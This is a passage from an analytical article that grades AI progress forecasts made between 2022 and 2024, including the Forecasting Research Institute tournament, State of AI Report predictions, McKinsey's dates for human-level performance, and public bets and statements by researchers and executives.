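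Its weakness in 2022 was that the recent record had begun to count against it. Other teams wrote that AI in particular domains was often ahead of expert predictions, and that the Metaculus median for a weak form of general AI had moved six years closer in that year alone. The disagreement was largely about which history to use. One team contrasted forecasters who projected from the last year or two with those who remembered some 75 years of disappointed hopes.

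Teams also argued that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would run into limits. One summary included the claim that current research was "a dead end for AGI". Others expected a shortage of training data, or doubted that systems good at single tasks would generalise. A more careful argument was that progress resembles an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it bends, and that nobody can tell in advance where the bend will come. This uncertainty is a better argument for a wide range than for a low median, since the bend may also come late.

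On the other side, teams cited the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models, more data and more computation will be enough without a new theoretical breakthrough. They also cited Gato, a DeepMind model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. One team worried that its own majority "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". That worry proved correct about the near future, although the team was discussing general AI by 2100.

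The clearest mistake in the written arguments was underestimating training costs. The tournament asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert, across all fields, said $60 million. Those who argued for low figures wrote that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of data would keep models small. Some expected less than $110 million even in 2030. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That summer, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledged that the 2024 forecast was already wrong.

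Discussion made some of these forecasts worse. On the 2030 spending question, experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the groups talked. The superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

On MATH, the superforecasters' revisions were in the right direction. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, five points above the score Minerva reached that summer. Steinhardt thought some had missed the news or run out of time. By October, their 95th percentile was around 90% or higher, judging by the probability Metaculus later gave of exceeding that figure. Their teammates' arguments may have helped, but any newspaper report on Minerva would have too, and the two effects can't be separated.

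### A tie across 38 questions

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores were spread), which is too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the 3rd percentile.

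Experts led on the AI questions but not overall, because only a small share of the questions were about AI and experts did worse on other topics, most clearly on climate.

| Quantity in 2024 | Expert median | Superforecaster median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

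Both groups were too optimistic about these technologies, especially the experts. The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, but both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Specialists may therefore tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and the AI experts may have done well because AI was the field where it happened. They may also have understood why language models would improve, which would fit their good forecast for QuALITY and their awareness of Minerva. Four questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

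### Why "no change" was hard to beat

The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either rule across the 38 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give a 5% probability to each of twenty unrelated events that each have a true chance of 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case her average Brier score is 0.0025, while a rule that always predicts 0% gets a perfect 0. If one event does happen, she scores 0.0475 and the rule scores 0.05, so she does only slightly better. Over a short period, a rule that ignores every risk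 can easily outscore a forecaster who has judged the risks correctly.

The rules had another advantage on slow-moving quantities. A forecaster who expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper had to be right about both the direction and the timing, whereas the no-change rule was accurate as long as the cost stayed about the same.

"No change" is still not a good forecast for AI. The record score on MATH was 50.3% in October 2022, and even under the strictest ruling it rose by 30 percentage points before the deadline. Participants did much better than a "no change" forecast on MATH but lost that advantage on questions where little changed.

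The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, but it cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares, which is why pooling did not correct either group's forecasts for the Olympiad.

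### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust, but participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks.

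People who disagreed about 2100 mostly agreed about 2024. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Where people's forecasts for 2024 were nearly the same, the 2024 results cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

The accuracy measure also covered every topic, so a participant's poor forecasts on hydrogen could offset good ones on MMLU. And a person who correctly expects rapid progress in AI may still think extinction unlikely, because that also depends on whether people keep control of the systems. So neither the near-zero correlation nor the experts' better record on benchmarks shows whether the superforecasters' low estimates of risk or the experts' higher ones were more accurate.

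Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts, was meant to help with questions that nobody can check for decades. People who scored better gave lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters scored better than experts. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The benchmark results are a further reason for caution, because when a whole group expects too little progress, a person can predict the group's forecasts perfectly and still be wrong about progress.

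Superforecasters and experts argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, but hardly changed their views on the long-run questions. Participants who commented on the 2023 announcement blamed the format as well as human stubbornness. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Another had wanted live calls to discuss the disagreements, because he doubted that people could work through such complicated subjects in comment threads.

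The long-run forecasts were not very stable either. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm that general AI existed by 2050. In a survey shortly afterwards, the median chance of general AI by 2070 was only 13%, under a definition that required cheap AI to fully replace human labour or transform society as deeply. The definitions differ, but participants also contradicted themselves within that survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave general AI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

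More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed by then that general AI existed, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. The question about advanced AI may be settled sooner. It requires one system that can survive a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 5% chance before 2035, while the experts' was 2046, with a 5% chance before 2029. By December 2026 language models could clearly answer the questions and solve the programming problems. One team had foreseen a different obstacle, that no laboratory would have much reason to build a system for exactly those four tasks, least of all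 the Atari game.

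## Industry panels and yearly prediction lists

Unlike participants in the 2022 tournament, who had to give a probability or a range with each answer, industry forecasters in the same years rarely gave either. The yearly State of AI Report has a respectable hit rate by its authors' own grading, but only half of the technical predictions they counted as hits clearly came true as worded. In 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey published dates for when AI would reach human-level performance at work. Most of the dates that have passed were for abilities in which McKinsey thought AI had already reached that level.

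### The State of AI Report's predictions

Nathan Benaich, who runs the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes the *State of AI Report* each October with changing co-authors. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the authors grade a year later as hits, partials or misses. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions contain 29 predictions. The scorecard on the report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists 15 hits, 5 partials and 9 misses, a hit rate of 52%, or 60% with half credit for partials.

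The original topic labels don't separate predictions about capability from predictions about business. The research label covers a billion-dollar training run, and the media label covers an AI-generated hit song. The table below keeps the original grades but sorts the predictions by what had to happen for each to come true.

| Edition | What people could do with AI or software tools | How developers trained models | Business and policy |
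|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | None | 1 hit, 1 miss | 4 hits, 1 partial, 2 misses |
| October 2023 | 2 hits, 1 miss | 1 miss | 3 hits, 2 partials, 1 miss |
| October 2024 | 3 hits, 1 miss | None | 2 hits, 2 partials, 2 misses |
| Total | 5 hits, 2 misses | 1 hit, 2 misses | 9 hits, 5 partials, 5 misses |

The ten technical predictions in the first two columns score 60%, and so do the other nineteen with half credit for partials. The State of AI Report's later review of its 2018 to 2024 editions concluded that its predictions were better on technology than on dealmakers and governments, but these three years show no such difference. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024) had drawn the opposite lesson, stating that its past predictions had overestimated how quickly some research would succeed and had been better on industry and policy.

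*State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) was published seven weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its list has no prediction about chatbots, and the closest it comes to predicting a new ability is a forecast that audio tools would attract 100,000 developers. These omissions did not lower the report's score, because Benaich and Hogarth grade only the predictions they made.

The format also affects the direction of errors, because somebody who predicts that an event will happen within a year can be wrong only by expecting too much. Both misses in the first column are of this kind: self-improving agents that would beat the state of the art in a complex environment, and a breakout video game built around generative AI. A few predictions went in the other direction, and one of those failed. Investment in humanoid robots was predicted to trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

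### Checking the technical hits

| Prediction (edition) | The authors' evidence | On the exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as Chinchilla (2022) | GPT-4, on a reported 13 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion | Just short, at 9.3 times |
| A Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects (2023) | Netflix and HBO productions | Met, but an easy prediction |
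| An AI-generated song enters the Billboard Hot 100 top ten or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 (2023) | "Heart on My Sleeve", and a song that reached number 27 in Germany | Not met by either song |
| An app or website by someone who cannot code goes viral (2024) | Formula Bot, with 100,000 visitors overnight | Unsupported, as this happened in 2022 |
| An open-source alternative surpasses o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | Met, clearly by May 2025 |
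| A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts an AI-generated paper (2024) | A workshop paper by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 | Met, with some human help |

The prediction about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was probably the boldest of the six. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* cites three benchmarks on which DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than o1. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper also includes several on which R1 scored lower.

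| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% |

R1 led o1 by less than a fifth of one problem on AIME and by one or two of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but trailed it by about eight questions on GPQA Diamond, the science test. In January, R1 had therefore roughly equalled o1. The prediction's deadline was October, however, and in May DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored 91.4% on AIME 2024 and 81.0% on GPQA Diamond. The prediction therefore counts as correct, at least if "open source" includes a model whose developer publishes the weights but not the training data.

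The evidence for the prediction about an AI-generated paper is also weaker than the grade suggests. Sakana withdrew its paper after the reviews, as it had agreed to do beforehand, so "accepted" is a slight overstatement. Zochi's ACL paper strengthens the case for counting the prediction as correct, although humans helped with that paper.

OpenAI never confirmed the 13-trillion-token figure for GPT-4, which came from a leak and reportedly counted repeated passes through the same text. The forecast was also that such a model would prove the value of more data over more parameters, which GPT-4 could not do because it was reportedly far larger than Chinchilla as well. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) puts the training data for Meta's Llama 3 models at 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times Chinchilla's total. The first of these models came out in April 2024, six months after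 the forecast's deadline.

Of the predictions counted as correct, the one about a song is the hardest to defend. "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, came out in April 2023, six months before the prediction. It spread online until streaming services removed it, and it never entered the Billboard top ten. The visual-effects forecast had a similar timing problem, since Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* had opened with AI-generated title credits in June 2023.

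Three of the six technical hits therefore hold up, which would reduce the technical hit rate from 60% to 30%. That may be too harsh, because the data prediction missed narrowly. There may also well be a better example than Formula Bot, given how many people without coding skills built apps with AI tools in 2025.

### How the authors grade themselves

One business prediction changed between publication and grading. Benaich (2023) predicted in *State of AI Report* that a large AI company would acquire a chip company focused on inference (running trained models). A year later, Benaich and Chalmers graded a version that said "acquires or builds". They marked it correct because Sam Altman was reportedly raising money for chips and several technology giants were designing their own. The scorecard now mentions the broader wording, but the State of AI Report page on grading still states that the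 authors never edit a prediction after publication.

Other grades are too harsh. The report had predicted that financial institutions would set up funds to lend against AI chips, and marked this a miss on the ground that nobody had yet borrowed this way. But in May 2024 CoreWeave, a company that rents out such chips, had announced a $7.5 billion loan facility led by the investment firm Blackstone. A facility for one borrower isn't quite a fund, but the prediction deserved at least partial credit. Benaich and Chalmers disclose that they invest in companies the report covers, though none of these grades obviously favours their investments. The errors look more like the result of quick work than a consistent effort to make the forecasts look accurate.

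The scorecard advises readers to be suspicious of predictions marked partly correct. One that certainly deserves suspicion is the prediction that regulators would investigate a generative AI media company over the US election, which received half credit in October 2024 because there was "still time". The scorecard gives the same explanation two years later. But the predictions marked correct need more checking, since several rest on an event that only resembles the one predicted. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) warns against this practice, calling it "rounding a nearby event into a complete success".

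### What a hit rate leaves out

The forecasters attached no probabilities to their predictions, so even perfect grading could not show whether they were calibrated. If Benaich had privately given each of the 29 predictions the same chance of a full hit, he would have been well calibrated only if that chance was close to 52%, the share that were full hits by the published grades.

| Private probability for every prediction | Average Brier score | What it would mean |
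|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | Far too cautious |
| 50% | 0.25 | Almost perfectly calibrated |
| 90% | 0.40 | Far too confident |

The published lists are compatible with all three. The middle row also shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which events are likelier than others. Readers can't detect that knowledge from a list without probabilities either.

The forecasters reply that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. That is a fair defence of the prediction that an open model would beat o1. It is much less convincing for the predictions that global AI governance would remain mostly voluntary and that Nvidia's challengers would fail to take much of its market, since both predicted little change and both came true. The forecasters also want their predictions to be enjoyable to read, so we can't assume their hit rate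 reflects their judgement about AI in general.

People are poor at judging how hard a prediction was unless a probability was recorded at the time. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review on the education site DeepLearning.AI, said most of the report's 2025 predictions seemed like matters of course. A year later, the report graded only two of the ten as correct, its lowest share for any edition.

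### McKinsey's dates for human-level performance

In June 2023, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* compared expert estimates from 2017 with new ones that took generative AI into account. The experts estimated when technology could match the median worker, and later the top quarter of workers, at abilities that jobs require. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* gives approximate dates for eight of these abilities in a chart description.

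| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | Due, but too vague to score |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | Roughly right on simple tests |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | Met, but probably a year or more late |
| Understanding language | 2055 | 2025 | Met |
| Sensing emotions | 2037 | 2030 | Not due |
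| Expressing emotions | 2048 | 2031 | Not due |
| Reasoning about emotions | 2050 | 2033 | Not due |
| Coordinating with several agents | 2045 | 2035 | Not due |

The experts left their estimates for three other abilities unchanged: producing language, presenting output and sensory perception. McKinsey expected AI to compete with top-quartile human performance on every ability before 2040, so that forecast is still unresolved.

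The chart description's dates for understanding language conflict with the original report, which moves the *earliest* year for median performance from 2027 to 2023. The description may refer to a later point in the experts' range, but the forecast date has passed either way.

Three of the four forecast dates that have passed were 2023 or earlier. The report came out in mid-2023, so these are mostly judgements about what AI could already do. The judgement on reasoning looks premature. GAIA, a benchmark from November 2023, consists of practical questions that require several steps and often a web search. People answered 92% of them correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can mostly solve, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in mid-2024, and the company's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% that December.

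The creativity date has better support. In September 2023 Koivisto and Grassini published an experiment that tested a small part of creative work. In it, 256 people and three chatbots suggested unusual uses for everyday objects such as a rope or a pencil. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, though the best human answers matched or beat them.

The 2017 estimates were real forecasts, and most of those that can be checked were far too late. AI roughly matched ordinary human reasoning on ARC-AGI almost twenty years before 2043. In language, AI systems passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a standard set of comprehension tests, in January 2021, six years before the earliest date in the original report. McKinsey's experts underestimated progress in language and reasoning, as did the academic researchers surveyed in those years.

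In 2023 McKinsey also narrowed the gap between its early and late scenarios, citing greater confidence. Its range for when machines would do half of the work people do now shrank from 35 years (2035–2070) to 30 years (2030–2060). The experts had just moved several estimates by two decades or more, which was a good reason to widen their ranges instead.

McKinsey's later work is only a limited check on its 2023 estimate that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 60 to 70% of working hours. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 57%, even though AI had improved a great deal in the intervening two and a half years. The drop shows how much such figures depend on the method, but it doesn't prove that the first estimate was too high, because that estimate was global and the second covers only the United States.

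Yee and colleagues also judged that AI still mostly lacked social and emotional skills, which fits McKinsey's dates of 2030 to 2033. However, AI may already have reached the forecast level on written tests. Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, and the models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. Test-takers have to identify the best response to a described situation, while a nurse or negotiator has to notice what someone is feeling and react at once. McKinsey did not specify a test for any of its dates, so graders in the 2030s could reasonably disagree about whether the forecasts came true.

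## Public statements and bets by researchers and executives

McKinsey published its dates in a report that anyone can look up. Researchers and executives more often forecast AI in interviews, essays and social media posts, which other people then repeat from memory. Most of the well-known people who said between 2022 and 2024 that AI would not soon do some specific thing were wrong, some within months. Elon Musk overestimated progress when he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

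Scoring a public statement fairly requires its original wording, a checkable claim, and either a date that has passed or an event that has settled the matter. Some famous disputes don't meet these requirements. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible as a person, would probably exist by 2029. Musk did not take the bet, and his forecast can't be scored yet.

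### Amodei on educated humans and Nobel laureates

In August 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model might soon seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to somebody who talked to it for an hour, and that this "could happen in two or three years". The three years ended in August 2026. In a second interview early that year, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel had already told him that he was right. The nearest formal test used five-minute chats instead of an hour-long conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a character. Participants mistook the model for the human 73% of the time.

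Patel added that he felt unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work. Amodei had not forecast this. In the 2023 transcript, he said that models might pass the threshold without being able to do most AI research or change how the economy works, partly because companies struggle to fit a chatbot into their routines. His forecast was right but modest, and because he had said "could", he would not strictly have been wrong if models had missed the threshold.

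Amodei also repeated his warning to the US Senate that models might help somebody carry out a large biological attack within two or three years. He thought the chance could be 50-50. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help. That is close to his forecast, although his own company made the judgement.

Amodei's best-known forecast is harder to state precisely. In October 2024, he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. Later versions are more confident. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a "strong belief" that it would arrive within a year or two. In the second interview with Patel, Amodei recalled writing that it would come in 2026, or maybe 2027. He called this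 a hunch, gave about even odds of one to two years, or perhaps one to three, and said it was "very clear" that no such system existed yet. In an essay from the same winter, he made the forecast conditional on AI trends continuing for another year or two.

By December 2026 AI had proved famous theorems, but it had not clearly shown all the other abilities in his original definition. Only the versions of his forecast that people remember can be wrong, because the 2024 sentence itself allows any date from 2026 onwards.

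Amodei's March 2025 forecast about coding shows how much the wording matters. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and in 2026 he told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. Jessica Taylor, who grades public forecasts each year, marked it false "in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions*, because lines of code are a poor measure of work. Amodei agrees that the criterion is weak. But the quotation she graded was not limited to particular companies, so it was wrong as a claim about programming in general.

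### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). BusinessLive (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which would extend the forecast's deadline to April 2026.

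The forecast failed on either date, as Musk's later statements imply. Taylor, NDTV (2026) and Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) quote three of these statements.

| When Musk spoke | What he forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 |
| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
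| August 2026 | Superhuman AI at anything digital | End of 2027 |

Musk's predicted date stayed between one and two years away for more than two years, and his latest version of the forecast no longer covers physical work. A forecast that keeps being pushed back is of very little use for judging when something will happen. Before 2024 he had predicted 2029, which could still prove to be his most accurate guess.

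Musk qualified his 2024 forecast with "my guess" and "probably", so one miss does not prove that he was overconfident. Taylor graded the claim "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. The size of Musk's error will be unknown until the system he predicted exists. If it arrives in 2030, his forecast will have been five years too early, while researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, will have been 17 years too late.

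Another failed forecast in Taylor's list came from an AI developer who posts as Aidan McLau. In 2024 he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. His forecast was closer than its grade suggests, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eleven months after his deadline. By comparison, the 2023 survey had put even odds on an achievement of that kind by 2050.

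In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They clearly did so on examinations, but he did not say what "outpace" meant at work. His main claim, that AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027, is not yet due. It will be hard to score even then, because an outcome can be plausible and still not happen.

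### Limits that AI passed

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on top of it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered such questions easily, as Aschenbrenner pointed out in his essays.

LeCun argued more broadly that a system trained only on text would have a poor grasp of the physical world. Language models' weak results at Angry Birds and robots' slow progress at manual tasks fit that argument fairly well. But he chose the table example because he thought it was a clear case, and he underestimated how much physical knowledge models could extract from text.

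François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In June 2024 he argued that language models mostly recombine what they have memorised, and that making them larger would not change this. He and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes for progress on the test. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and after four years of little progress many people expected further gains to take years, according to Grey and Segerie. In December 2024 o3 scored 76% within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

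This result hurt Chollet's reputation more than it weakened his claim about size. GPT-4.5, a very large model that lacked o3's long reasoning, scored only about 10% in early 2025. OpenAI had also included public ARC-AGI puzzles in o3's training. Chollet immediately acknowledged o3 as a real advance and predicted it might score below 30% on the next version of the test. He was right, as the o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. But the new test did not stay hard for long either. It came out in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it in February 2026.

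Mathematicians made a similar mistake about FrontierMath in November 2024. Fields medallist Terence Tao expected its problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, thought that getting even one right was well beyond existing systems. The best models solved about 2% of the problems at the time, and OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% six weeks later.

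Epoch AI had shown these mathematicians some of the hardest problems, but about a quarter of the benchmark's problems were closer in difficulty to those in a hard undergraduate contest. The early jump therefore does not refute Tao, who may have been describing only the problems he had seen. His forecast still looks too cautious, because by January 2026 a model had solved almost a third of a harder set that Epoch AI added later.

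In December 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted that GPT-4 would still make up facts, reason unreliably and make foolish mistakes, and that it would not be AGI. All of this was true when the model came out three months later. But he gave no error rates, so GPT-4 could have improved a great deal without proving him wrong. He was less accurate with a more specific prediction, that developers would not be able to connect the model's output reliably to other software. Within months, many were building products that connected the two, though with frequent errors.

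### The 2022 bet against short timelines

Bets are less vague because both sides agree on the terms in advance. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question about MATH, and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to challenge a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a second bet that no more than one would happen by 2030, in which the other side would risk three times as much as they did. One person accepted each bet.

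| Milestone | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Probably not met |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations, or hardware costing $1 billion to rent | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Met by the end of 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | No known published result |
| Olympiad gold | Met in July 2025 |
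| A robot that handles the dishes at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of loads | No known demonstration |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No known evidence from Tesla |

The MMLU condition was stricter than it looked. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, so even an excellent model would struggle to reach 80% in that subject.

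Barnett and Besiroglu would lose the bet if two milestones were met, and the second was met less than six months before the deadline. Both had conceded long before then, Barnett on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu that December. The models that won gold scored exactly the minimum required, so with one point fewer, the bet could have depended on the disputed cost of a training run. After Minerva's success in mid-2022, Barnett estimated that he had a 50% chance of winning, which looks reasonable.

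He was much harder on himself. He had relied on others' descriptions of MATH as a difficult test, and when he finally looked at the problems, he judged about 80% of them routine. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. The cost of training runs was already rising fast enough to pass his threshold in time. The robot was the only milestone he still thought he had judged correctly.

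Readers questioned whether the bet tested the claims in the post that prompted it. Someone who sees a 30% chance of imminent danger may think the milestones less likely than not, so refusing even odds would not show a lack of conviction. Money is also worth less to someone who expects AI to upend the world before the bet pays out. In an earlier bet on the end of the world, the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, at the start. Yudkowsky must repay him with a bonus if the world survives to 2030.

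### Exams, medals and pictures

In January 2023 Barnett bet on fast progress instead. Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on one of his midterm exams, and he bet Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm two months later. Its training data might have included the answers, which Caplan had discussed online, but it also got an A on a new exam. Two A's do not satisfy the terms of the bet, but Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, said he expected to lose this one.

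In February 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Olympiad contestant, published competing forecasts. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests would be able to win gold, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI won gold in 2025. Yudkowsky won, having given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, though he also thought it unlikely. If no AI had succeeded, Christiano's forecast would have been better by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% against 84%). Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and none did.

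Scott Alexander made a smaller bet in June 2022. He bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. A program had to get at least three of five scenes exactly right, with ten attempts at each. Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures in which robots replaced the people, but withdrew the claim when readers objected. He won the bet in the spring of 2025, shortly before the deadline, with pictures from an OpenAI image generator.

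### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made the most ambitious of these bets. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four are within reach of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what people can do, including Pulitzer-quality books and Nobel-quality discoveries. Brundage therefore needs at least two from the hardest group.

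Brundage also accepted poor odds. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks only $2,000. Brundage's side of the bet is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. The money is a weak incentive, however, because each man has promised to donate his stake to a charity of his own choice if he wins.

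The bet is not due for another year. In September 2026 Marcus estimated that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks, but he has an interest in the answer. Taylor thought at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The mathematical task, to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check, also looks much closer to being solved than one would think from Marcus's estimate, given how many machine-checked proofs AI systems produced in 2026. The judges will require success on each of 20 papers from different areas. They will also count a task as feasible if nobody has attempted it but a modest budget would have been enough, which helps Brundage.

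### Why both kinds of claim failed

The outcomes differ sharply between narrow claims about what AI would not do and broad claims about human-level ability.

| Claim | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: text cannot teach a model that objects move with a table | For ever | Wrong within 14 months |
| Caplan: no A's on five of six exams | 6 years | First A after 2 months |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one of seven milestones | 3 years 9 months | Second milestone after 3 years 3 months |
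| Amodei: seems like an educated person for an hour | 2 to 3 years | Roughly right |
| Musk: smarter than any one human | 21 months | Still not achieved after 32 months |

When AI progress is fast but uneven, a sceptic who says AI cannot do a particular task and an enthusiast who says it can do everything are both likely to be wrong, because a single counterexample refutes either claim. Suppose that AI learns to do 80 out of 100 human tasks in two years. A sceptic who picks one task at random and predicts failure has a 20% chance of being right, and an enthusiast who predicts success on all 100 is certain to be wrong. Neither person's mistake shows that the other understood AI better.

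Sceptics who name tasks that AI can't do may do worse than chance, because the publicity encourages developers to work on those tasks. Chollet's prizes encouraged people to work on ARC-AGI, and FrontierMath gave laboratories a difficult test on which to advertise their scores. The predicted limits that held best concerned physical work, such as washing dishes, or reliability over many attempts, such as driving 100,000 miles. A developer can't disprove limits of these kinds with one impressive result.

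### The forecasts people remember

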